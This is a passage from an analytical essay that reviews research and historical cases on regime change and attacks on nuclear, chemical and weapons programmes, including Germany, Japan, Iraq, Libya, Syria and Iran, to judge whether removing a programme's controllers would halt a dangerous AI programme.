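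They compared pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 and counted "militarized interstate disputes", which range from threats and displays of force to full wars. Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, sets out their results for the five or ten years after a regime change:

| What the intervener did | Disputes between intervener and target |
| --- | --- |
| Installed a new leader only | More |
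| Installed a new leader and new institutions | No clear change |
| Restored a former leader | Fewer |
| Changed the regime covertly, by any of these means | More |

The increases are between half a percentage point and two percentage points a year. Hashimoto calls this small and thinks it reasonable to conclude that regime change has almost no effect on conflict between the two states. But an extra two points a year can add up to as much as 18 points over a decade, enough to matter to a government deciding on regime change. His more damaging complaint is that many of the results change when the researchers make different but reasonable choices about the data.

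The main evidence on the other side comes from *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008), which covers every period of peace that followed a ceasefire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the war had ended with a foreign-imposed regime change. This advantage faded over time if the victor had installed a puppet, but not if it had imposed a democracy. Reiter writes that imposing a new regime was also a more reliable way to keep the peace than sending peacekeeping troops.

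Both findings can be true, because the studies compare different things. Lo and colleagues looked only at states that had just fought a war, so they compared defeated enemies that got a new regime with those that didn't. Downes and O'Rourke also included coups and other removals in peacetime, and assumed that any effect ended within ten years. Hashimoto thinks this limit may have hidden a lasting improvement, like the one that followed the Allied victory over Germany and Japan.

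Downes and O'Rourke's cases are probably the better guide for a government that wants to stop an AI programme, because such a government is much more likely to consider a killing or a covert operation than the conquest and occupation of a great power. In their study, covert action and replacing only the leader had the worst results.

The longer peace may also result from weakness, since a country whose army and economy are in ruins can't easily attack anyone. Reiter wrote in 2011 that Iraq and Afghanistan had plenty of problems but would not be attacking their neighbours soon. If weakness keeps the peace, it can also make civil war more likely, and Reiter reports both effects. This kind of peace gives less protection against a dangerous laboratory, because an accident there doesn't require an army.

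Lo and colleagues also found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. This is some reason to doubt that a written agreement would hold a successor to a halt. But enemies who distrust each other most may insist on the strictest terms, which would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. A ceasefire is mainly a promise to stop fighting, so the finding isn't evidence of how well inspectors can police a laboratory.

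### Whether a democracy follows

Puppets and democracies produce different results, so it matters how often a democracy follows. Downes and Monten examined every foreign-imposed regime change of the twentieth century. On average, the target states became little more democratic than similar states that had not gone through one, and were no more likely to become stable democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

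Removing the leader while leaving the rest of the regime in place was the type of intervention least likely to produce democracy. Building new institutions helped, but only where conditions already favoured democracy, as in Japan and West Germany, which had industrial economies and little ethnic or linguistic division when the Americans occupied them in 1945. Interventions could also succeed by restoring an earlier democracy, as the Allies did in France and Belgium, although these countries already knew how to run one. According to Downes and Monten, poor and weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

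Peceny shows that the result for institution-building depends heavily on which countries are compared. The full dataset had 107 regime changes, going back to 1816. Downes and Monten first compared states where interveners had promoted democratic institutions with all the others, in a model with 6,618 observations, and found a strong positive relationship. When they used matching, which compares each target only with countries that resembled it beforehand, the relationship was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. Peceny agrees that the matched result deserves more weight, because thousands of the other observations may not be comparable.

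Peceny is less happy with the list of cases. It omits the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in Bosnia, because no foreign power removed a leader there. It also omits El Salvador, where he thinks American pressure on an allied government helped produce a more democratic one. Including such cases might make intervention look better, but adding omitted failures, such as American support for the UNITA rebels in Angola, might make it look worse. He suspects the additions would roughly cancel out, though he admits nobody can be sure.

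Even a transition to democracy would not guarantee that the AI programme stops. India began and later resumed its pursuit of nuclear weapons under elected governments. A democratic successor may be less likely to attack those who intervened but still want to continue the programme.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Governments usually overthrow adversaries with whom they already have serious disputes and whom they would be most likely to fight anyway. Suppose that hostile pairs of states have a 30 per cent chance of a clash in the next decade, that other pairs have a 2 per cent chance, and that only hostile states overthrow each other's governments, which doesn't change the chance of a clash. A researcher who compared pairs in which one state had overthrown the other's government with friendly pairs would find clashes 15 times as often, and might blame regime change for the whole difference.

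Researchers try to correct for this selection effect with control variables, such as the two countries' relative power. Hashimoto doubts that the nine or ten variables in Downes and O'Rourke's models are enough, because they predict conflict poorly. They also can't capture things nobody has measured, such as how determined the leaders were. Ray similarly objects that some of the controls in Downes's book may be consequences of regime change, so holding them constant would remove part of the effect the models are supposed to measure.

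Studying only successful removals can also make removal look better than it is. Downes and O'Rourke had no list of failed open attempts, so they studied only the open interventions that removed somebody. A government deciding whether to act doesn't yet know whether it will succeed. Of the 57 covert American attempts on their list, 32 failed. According to Hashimoto's account of their argument, failure leaves the targeted leader in charge and can turn a tense relationship into open hostility.

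Malis, Querubin and Satyanath (2020), in *Persistent Failure?*, reviewed research on many kinds of foreign intervention, which overwhelmingly reports failure. They suggest three possible reasons: the statistics may be misleading because of problems like those above, researchers may have misunderstood what the interveners wanted, or governments may really keep repeating a policy that doesn't work. The second possibility matters here because a state that overthrew a government to gain a market or punish a broken promise may not have cared whether relations improved. A state that wanted only to end a weapons programme might not care much either.

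Regime change should be compared with leaving the regime in place, a point made in the reply to Downes in Boston Review. Downes came closer to this by comparing successful regime changes with failed ones. That comparison has a weakness, because the leaders who survive may be the ones with the strongest armies or the most loyal guards.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) better separates the effect of losing a leader from the circumstances that made someone want him gone. It covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Once an attempt is under way, survival often depends on luck, such as whether the gun jams or the bullet narrowly misses. Countries where the leader died should therefore resemble countries where he survived, even in ways nobody has measured. If the two groups then develop differently, the leader's death is probably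 the reason.

Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they hastened the end of large ones.

This is the strongest evidence in the literature that killing one person can change a country's course, and it conflicts with the more pessimistic studies of regime change. But it applies to foreign removal only with reservations. Jones and Olken counted attempts by any kind of assassin, including lone gunmen, who don't install a successor or send inspectors as a foreign government might. An autocrat's death at the hands of a citizen may leave room for reformers, whereas a killing by a foreign state may discredit anyone who wants to cooperate with that state. Jones and Olken also compared successful attempts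 with failed ones. Since an autocrat who survives may become more repressive, part of the 13 points could come from the harm done by failures. A government deciding whether to act needs to know how a killing compares with no attempt at all.

### Attacks on nuclear facilities

The closest statistical work on weapons programmes concerns attacks on their facilities. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target country's ability to build a nuclear bomb. They found that peacetime attacks had caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the attackers missed their targets or didn't know where the important ones were.

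There is little evidence on peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a summary of their research, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found only two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. In both cases the programme's main facilities were in one place and the Israelis knew where it was. The raid on Iraq also had an indirect benefit, because France, previously a critical supplier to Iraq's nuclear programme, refused to help it afterwards.

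An attacker is less likely to find these conditions in an AI programme. Large data centres are easy to see, but a company can train a model across several sites and copy the weights to others. An attack might frighten off a foreign chip supplier, which would be useful against a country that can't make its own chips but would do little against a programme that already has enough or can get them at home.

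Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. The same is likely to be true of removing controllers. Early on, a programme may depend on a few people and one budget. Once it has a large staff and several sites, it may no longer depend on the person who started it.

These results also depend on which programmes states choose to attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers 1941 to 2000 and compares the programmes that states attacked with those they seriously considered attacking. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. If the most feared governments are also the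 most determined to have a bomb, they will tend to rebuild after an attack, and attacks will look less effective than they would be against less determined governments.

None of these datasets records whether removing a leader or government ended a dangerous programme. Kreps and Fuhrmann measured delay after attacks on facilities, and the other researchers measured violence, relations between states or democracy. Results on those measures could be a poor guide to whether a programme ended. A stable, friendly successor might continue the work with the intervener's approval, while a country in a civil war might lack the money and electricity to continue it.

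## Weapons programmes after a removal in Germany, Japan, Iraq, Libya and Syria

The best evidence on whether removing rulers ends a weapons programme comes from Germany, Japan, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all lost their rulers after running nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. Five cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show which steps between removal and halt succeeded and which failed.

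| Country | Who removed the rulers | Who held the materials and experts next | What outsiders could inspect | Whether the programme stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1945 | Allied armies | Four occupying powers, which took many of the experts home | Everything, each in its own zone | Yes, though some of its uranium and staff went to the Soviet bomb project |
| Japan, 1945 | The United States and its allies, who kept the emperor | An American-led occupation | Everything | Yes |
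| Iraq, 2003 | An American-led coalition | The coalition in law, and looters at many sites | Everything the coalition could find | It had already stopped |
| Libya, 2011 | Rebels with NATO air support | A transitional government, then rival governments and militias | Declared sites, when the fighting allowed | The ruler had given it up in 2003, but remnants were left |
| Syria, 2024 | Rebels | A new government led by the rebels | Any site the inspectors could safely reach | The successor is destroying remnants, and inspectors haven't finished |

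### Germany after 1918 and after 1945

Germany lost its ruler at the end of both world wars, with very different results for its weapons. In November 1918 a revolution forced Kaiser Wilhelm II to abdicate, and the republic that replaced him signed the Treaty of Versailles the next year. The treaty allowed Germany an army of 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The victors sent several hundred officers, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, to see that Germany complied.

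These officers supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of artillery pieces and millions of rifles. But Germans still ran the government, the army and the factories, and the inspectors relied on German liaison officers to get into barracks and plants. The army hid weapons at home and, by agreement with the Soviet Union, also worked on Soviet territory, where no inspector could go. German pilots trained at Lipetsk, tank crews trained near Kazan, and chemists tested poison gas at Tomka.

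The commission's officers reported many violations, but their governments had little desire to punish the cheating, and the commission left in early 1927. In the terms of the expected-harm model, detection was fairly good but enforcement was close to zero. The more democratic successor government didn't solve the problem either, because the republic kept an officer corps that wanted to rearm, and some ministers helped it. In 1935 Hitler openly announced an air force and a conscript army.

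By the summer of 1945, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had divided Germany into zones and assumed supreme authority over it. The occupiers were therefore the successor authority, and no German government remained that could evade them.

The German nuclear programme that the Allies took over turned out to be small. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues had continued with reactor experiments. Their last reactor, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in the south-west, never sustained a chain reaction.

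Alsos, an American mission of soldiers and scientists, moved with the advancing armies to find out how close Germany had come to an atomic bomb. It searched for uranium, papers and people. In April 1945, with British help, it took about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from a plant near Stassfurt, in what was to be the Soviet zone. Britain then held ten German nuclear scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Some of them at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, which was good evidence that they had not been close to a bomb themselves.

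Germany's weapons programmes did not disappear entirely, even though the occupying powers had access that few outsiders will ever get again. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Yuli Khariton, a physicist who took part in the search, later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, thought the find had saved them about a year. Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who had made uranium metal for the German programme, went on to make it for the Soviet one. The United States recruited more than 1,600 German specialists, the best known of whom were rocket engineers. Sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists discovered in 1938, later entered the American and Soviet arsenals, and eventually Syria's.

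This counts as a halt if the concern was a German bomb, but not if it was the bomb itself, because the victors divided the programme's resources among themselves.

The occupiers backed up the seizures with law. In April 1946 the Allied Control Council, through which the four powers governed jointly, issued Law No. 25. It banned applied nuclear physics and other research of military value, and put the remaining laboratories under supervision. These restrictions lasted in some form until West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in May 1955.

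By then the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its own territory, but the promise didn't cover making them in other countries. In 1957 and 1958 his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, reached agreements with France and Italy on joint work that could have included nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle stopped this work after he came to power in France. West Germany did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, until 1975.

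Occupation therefore enforced the halt for about ten years. After that, the halt depended on German consent, international inspection and protection by American troops. It's hard to say how much each contributed, but the Strauss episode suggests that a decade of total control had not settled whether Germany would seek nuclear weapons.

### Japan and the wrong machines

Japan had two small nuclear projects during the war. Yoshio Nishina, working for the army at the Riken institute in Tokyo, tried to separate the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Bunsaku Arakatsu, working for the navy in Kyoto, planned to separate it with centrifuges. Neither project got far; Japan had very little uranium, and an air raid in April 1945 burned down the building that housed Nishina's apparatus.

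The removal in Japan was less thorough than in Germany. Emperor Hirohito and most of the civil service stayed, and the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, gave his orders through the Japanese government. This worked because several hundred thousand foreign troops were there to enforce them. In September 1945 MacArthur's headquarters banned research on separating uranium. The Japanese case suggests that outsiders can control a state's weapons programme without destroying the state, provided they command the people still running it.

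Two months later American soldiers destroyed Japan's cyclotrons at Riken, in Osaka and in Kyoto. Physicists used these machines, which accelerate charged particles, to study atomic nuclei and to make radioactive tracers for biology and medicine. They could not have produced useful quantities of uranium for a bomb. Nishina had received permission to keep using his for biological and medical work, but the Americans withdrew it, cut up the machines and sank the Riken ones in Tokyo Bay.

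American scientists protested, and the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, conceded that his department had made a mistake. The department had sent the order in his name without asking anyone who understood the machines. The occupiers misjudged which equipment was dangerous even though they had full access to it.

American officials also made a deliberate and much worse choice about biological weapons. Shiro Ishii and his colleagues in Unit 731, an army unit in occupied Manchuria, had killed prisoners in experiments with plague, anthrax and other diseases. The officials gave them immunity from prosecution in exchange for their results, so the United States had the data from Japan's biological programme after the programme ended.

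The Allied ban on nuclear research in Japan ended with the occupation in April 1952. Within two years the Japanese parliament had approved money for a reactor, and a law of 1955 restricted nuclear work to peaceful purposes. Japan now owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and has the engineers to make bombs if a government asked for them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check that Japan isn't making bombs.

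Occupation kept Japan from nuclear work for less than seven years. In the seven decades since, Japanese governments have chosen not to build a bomb, for reasons including public revulsion after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the American promise to defend the country. Germany and Japan, which Downes and Monten judged to have favourable conditions for imposed institutions, are the strongest examples of a removal that ended in a lasting halt. Both halts required the country's unconditional surrender in a world war.

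### Iraq: full access and no arsenal

American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad three weeks later. The invading governments then had access that years of UN inspection had never provided. The Iraq Survey Group, made up of more than a thousand people from the United States, Britain and Australia, could enter any site, read captured files and question imprisoned officials, eventually including Saddam Hussein.

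The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its later stages, concluded in his final 2004 report that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. It therefore had no active arsenal for the removal to stop.

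Duelfer also judged that Saddam's main aim was to end sanctions, and that he wanted to rebuild some of these weapons afterwards. Defenders of the invasion can argue from this that it may have prevented a later programme. But the evidence came mostly from the questioning of Saddam and his aides, and the group found no written plan. The argument also assumes that sanctions would have collapsed. Saddam had kept to the halt for twelve years under sanctions, even though nobody trusted him.

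Saddam didn't prove that he had stopped the programme. Duelfer thought he wanted Iran, the enemy he feared most, to go on suspecting that he had chemical weapons. He faced a version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the openness that would have satisfied the United States would also have shown Iran that he was weak. The last of the four links had failed while Saddam was still in power, because outsiders couldn't tell that the programme had stopped. They overthrew a government that had already done most of what they wanted.

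The occupation then showed that legal authority over nuclear material does not guarantee custody of it. The IAEA had sealed about 500 tonnes of natural uranium and nearly two tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, just south of Baghdad. In April 2003 the Iraqi guards fled. American troops reached the complex within days but did not secure all of it, and looters broke into the stores. Nearby villagers tipped out the uranium powder to store water in the barrels.

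IAEA inspectors, whom the Americans let back for a short visit in June, estimated that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds could have been lost. Nobody could have made a bomb from that amount of unenriched material, so the danger was mainly to the villagers' health. The United States bought back barrels from the villagers, flew out the low-enriched uranium in 2004 and helped to ship the rest to Canada in 2008. The losses at Tuwaitha could have been catastrophic if its stores had held weapons-grade material. Tuwaitha was also the best-known nuclear site in Iraq, so the coalition had little excuse for not knowing where to send guards.

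Other sites fared worse. In October 2004 Iraq's interim government told the IAEA that more than 340 tonnes of high explosive were missing from the al-Qaqaa complex, including a type that can help set off a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials blamed looters, while the Pentagon suggested that some of it might have been removed before American troops arrived. Neither account reflects well on the coalition's custody. The IAEA also saw from satellite pictures that whole buildings had disappeared from former nuclear sites, along with the precision machine tools inside.

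Some of the experts dispersed too. US Central Command reported that an air strike near Mosul in January 2015 had killed a man known as Abu Malik, who had worked at Muthanna, Saddam's main chemical weapons plant, before joining al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. He later became a chemical weapons engineer for Islamic State, which went on to use mustard gas. The gas was crude, and Abu Malik was only one engineer, not a whole programme. But Islamic State was much harder to deter than Saddam's government, which had feared retaliation.

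An occupying army can miss many weapons even in a thorough search lasting years. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops in Iraq had come across roughly 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs between 2004 and 2011. All of them dated from before 1991, so they don't contradict Duelfer's conclusion about an active programme.

Other countries had to rely on the occupiers' account for most of this, because the UN's chemical and biological inspectors had left just before the invasion and never went back. The Survey Group's main finding was still believable, because it embarrassed the governments that had paid for it. Independent checking would have been much more necessary if the group had reported a large arsenal.

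Iraq's later governments did not revive its weapons programmes. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009 and finished destroying the chemical weapons remnants it had declared in 2018. The halt has outlasted the occupation, which is evidence for the third link, though those governments inherited no working programme and were fighting urgent wars at home.

### Libya: disarmed first, overthrown later

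In Libya, disarmament began before the leader was removed. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Qaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He stayed in power and let foreigners take the equipment away. The following month American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and components to Tennessee, including parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

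The invasion of Iraq may have hurried a deal that Qaddafi was already inclined to make. Supporters of the war often say that Saddam's overthrow frightened him into it, and the timing fits. But Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who had negotiated with the Libyans, wrote that they had offered to give up their chemical weapons as early as 1999. Sanctions were also hurting Libya's economy, and in October 2003 Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to the country.

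Qaddafi gave up his bargaining power in stages. In November 2009 Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft collect its last highly enriched uranium, which sat in casks at a lightly guarded research site for about a month. According to American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, Qaddafi was unhappy with what he had received in return for disarming. The uranium left that December, fourteen months before the country revolted.

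NATO aircraft supported the rebels from March 2011, and in October fighters caught Qaddafi near Sirte and killed him. The nuclear programme could not restart, because its equipment had gone to Tennessee under the 2003 agreement. The agreement's clearest benefit was that it made Qaddafi's removal less dangerous. Without it, the centrifuge parts would have been in a country where militias were emptying the arsenals.

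Libya had destroyed a little over half of the roughly 25 tonnes of mustard agent it had declared when its destruction equipment broke down in February 2011, just before the fighting drove the inspectors out. The rest survived the war under guard. The new authorities then reported chemical weapons that Qaddafi had hidden, and in January 2012 inspectors confirmed several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

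Libya's new government disclosed what Qaddafi's had concealed, which counts in its favour. With American, Canadian and German help, Libya destroyed the last of its mustard agent by early 2014, a few months before the country split between rival governments. Around 500 tonnes of chemicals that could be used to make weapons remained. A Danish ship removed them in 2016, and a German plant finished destroying them in January 2018, more than six years after Qaddafi's death.

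Libya also kept a few thousand drums of natural uranium in the south. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors found that ten of them, holding about 2.5 tonnes, were missing from a site outside the government's control. The forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controls much of the country, said they had found the drums a few kilometres away. The loss was small, because natural uranium needs a great deal of processing before it can be used in a weapon. Still, nobody found out how poorly the drums were guarded until twelve years after Gaddafi's removal.

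### What North Korea and Iran said about Libya

Qaddafi's fall also affected governments that still had programmes. Perkovich's warning that other rulers learn from removals to keep their weapons rests largely on this case. In March 2011, days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had used promises of security to disarm Libya and had then attacked it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korea's state news agency cited Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers who had been killed after losing their nuclear programmes. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, senior North Korean officials angrily rejected the comparison.

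Ali Khamenei drew the same lesson in a speech in March 2011. He mocked Qaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for very little, and contrasted this with Iran's refusal to retreat.

These statements are better evidence of what the two governments wanted others to hear than of what drove their decisions. North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so events in Libya can't be why it first wanted them. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in 2015, four years after Khamenei's speech. The lesson of Libya didn't rule out a deal, but it may have increased the concessions needed to reach one, since both governments could cite Libya whenever an American negotiator offered guarantees.

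The Libyan precedent is worse for a successor than for an incumbent. Qaddafi kept most of his agreement to give up his weapons programmes, yet the governments that made it with him helped to overthrow him eight years later. They intervened because his army was advancing on Benghazi and he had threatened to show the rebels there no mercy. But anyone whom outsiders ask to surrender a weapons programme can reasonably wonder what those outsiders might later consider sufficient reason to overthrow them.

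### Syria: what a willing successor can reveal

Bashar al-Assad of Syria also agreed to disarm while he was in power. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Assad's government denied responsibility but, under Russian and American pressure, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avert air strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

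That was a large achievement for an inspected limit on a hostile ruler, but it was incomplete. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), never accepted Syria's declaration as accurate. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that its staff have raised since 2014, of which they had resolved only seven. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in March 2017, when the declared stockpile no longer existed. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, the first time they had done this to any member, but Assad did not become more forthcoming.

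Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Foreign governments had armed various sides in the civil war, but no foreign army invaded to depose him, and the leader of the offensive, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. The case is therefore evidence of how much a successor can reveal when it wants to be open, but not of whether outsiders can end a programme by removing a ruler.

This successor had unusually strong reasons to want that. Assad had used the weapons against the rebels and the towns they held, so the new government could condemn the programme without giving up anything it valued. It also needed foreign money and recognition. Newsday (2026) reported that the OPCW restored Syria's rights one day after the United States announced it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. A successor that saw its predecessor's programme as a source of national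 strength would have very different incentives.

OPCW inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. Assad had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By January 2026 its teams had visited 19, only four of which Assad had declared, according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*. By late May they had visited more than 20, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. At that pace, about 20 sites in 14 months, the remaining hundred or so would take another six years, though this is a rough estimate because some sites will need more attention than others.

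The handover of documents went faster. UN News' *Syria* reports that by the Syrian government's count in June, it had handed over more than 60,000 pages and there had been 32 inspection visits, including repeat visits. In October the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, put the total at more than 100,000 documents, though given the earlier count he probably meant pages. The inspectors have to read them, and an uncooperative government might also send that many to keep them busy, so the finds on the ground are better evidence of good faith.

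In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in them, and a second one in further samples in January. In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Assad had hidden all of this from the inspectors for more than a decade.

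In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were apparently empty. Anews' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026) reports that the American envoy Tammy Bruce described the weapons that inspectors were in Syria to see destroyed as Category 3, a class that covers unfilled munitions and related equipment, and mentioned empty M4000 bombs. Destroying empty bombs makes it harder to use any chemicals that may still be hidden, but the agreement with Assad removed far more poison by weight than his overthrow has so far.

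That comparison isn't entirely fair to the successor government, which could destroy only what Assad had left. A small hidden remainder may also matter more than a large declared stock, since it was used in later attacks that killed people. Coercion and inspection removed the weapons Assad was willing to declare, but it took a new government to start finding the rest.

A government that cooperates with inspectors can still lose weapons material to thieves or to local commanders acting without its approval. In January 2026 Syria's army opened an investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area. The government told the OPCW's inspectors about the investigation, and the OPCW's report gives no indication that the government had hidden the cylinders. In May the OPCW was still waiting for the full findings.

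Outsiders sometimes hindered the disarmament of Syria. Regional fighting forced the OPCW's staff to leave the country on 17 March 2026, and they did not resume visits until the spring. Syria's ambassador to the UN, Ibrahim Olabi, complained that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the destruction work and led to cancelled visits. Israel had begun bombing suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall, saying that it wanted to keep them from extremists. Its fear was understandable, since al-Sharaa had once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch and nobody yet knew how he would behave. But bombing such sites can spread poison and destroy evidence that inspectors need.

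### Rewarding a successor before the work is finished

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to answer all the outstanding questions first, but 19 of the 26 were still open at the end of June, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Member states had got round this requirement in November 2025 by allowing the council to take progress into account.

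The case for restoring Syria's rights is that the new government had inherited both the penalty and the unresolved questions about the weapons programme, and some of the answers may have been lost with Assad's files. A government that opens its sites has less reason to keep cooperating if it is treated the same as one that gasses civilians. The case against is that the council gave up a reward it could have withheld until the work was complete. The restored rights were fairly modest, covering votes, seats and offices in the organisation, and Syria still had to declare and destroy its weapons. On the same day, the council also approved arrangements for checking the two storage sites. On balance the decision looks sensible, although it would look less so if Syria now lost interest in cooperating.

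The inspection and destruction of Syria's chemical weapons are still unfinished. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report from Syria's state news agency. *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*, from Arab News, describes how the Syrian delegation in The Hague asked the same month for a joint timetable to finish the work. Syria has a reason to press for a date because it wants the exceptional measures against it to end. Al-Shaibani has admitted that land mines, damaged sites and missing records are still obstacles.

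A lack of money may keep the inspectors from keeping up with the work in Syria. Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate that this work will need about €12.3 million extra in 2027. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the organisation's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states in November that it was short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. The shortfall was mainly due to unpaid US dues. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution, an American weapons expert said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), and the OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, while the Syrian government was asking the inspectors to work faster.

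## Iran's nuclear programme after the killing of Ali Khamenei

Syria's new government opened its predecessor's weapons sites to inspectors, but Iran's new leader has kept almost all of his country's nuclear sites closed to them. Iran is the most direct recent test of whether removing a programme's controllers halts it, because foreign states killed its ruler while it still had the material for a bomb. The result is hard to interpret because the same states had bombed the nuclear sites eight months earlier.

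### From the first strikes to the stalled talks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day.

The Israeli campaign lasted until 24 June and killed several of Iran's military and nuclear leaders, as well as scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

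In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, when the agency's board demanded fuller reports. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by 27 February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every declared nuclear facility that the bombing had missed, except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities. American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks on 26 February, and technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week.

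The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and their first strikes killed Khamenei. In March, Iran's clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The new attacks damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

The heaviest fighting eased in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The memorandum collapsed within weeks and the bombing restarted. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. By 12 November Donald Trump was suggesting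 that he didn't need a deal.

### What the attackers said they wanted

Trump has said that a major reason for the 2026 war was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons. But Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* points out that he has also insisted the strikes of June 2025 had already "obliterated" the programme. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports other reasons from his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, who said that Washington had to act before Israel attacked and provoked retaliation against Americans, and that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a "shield" around its nuclear work.

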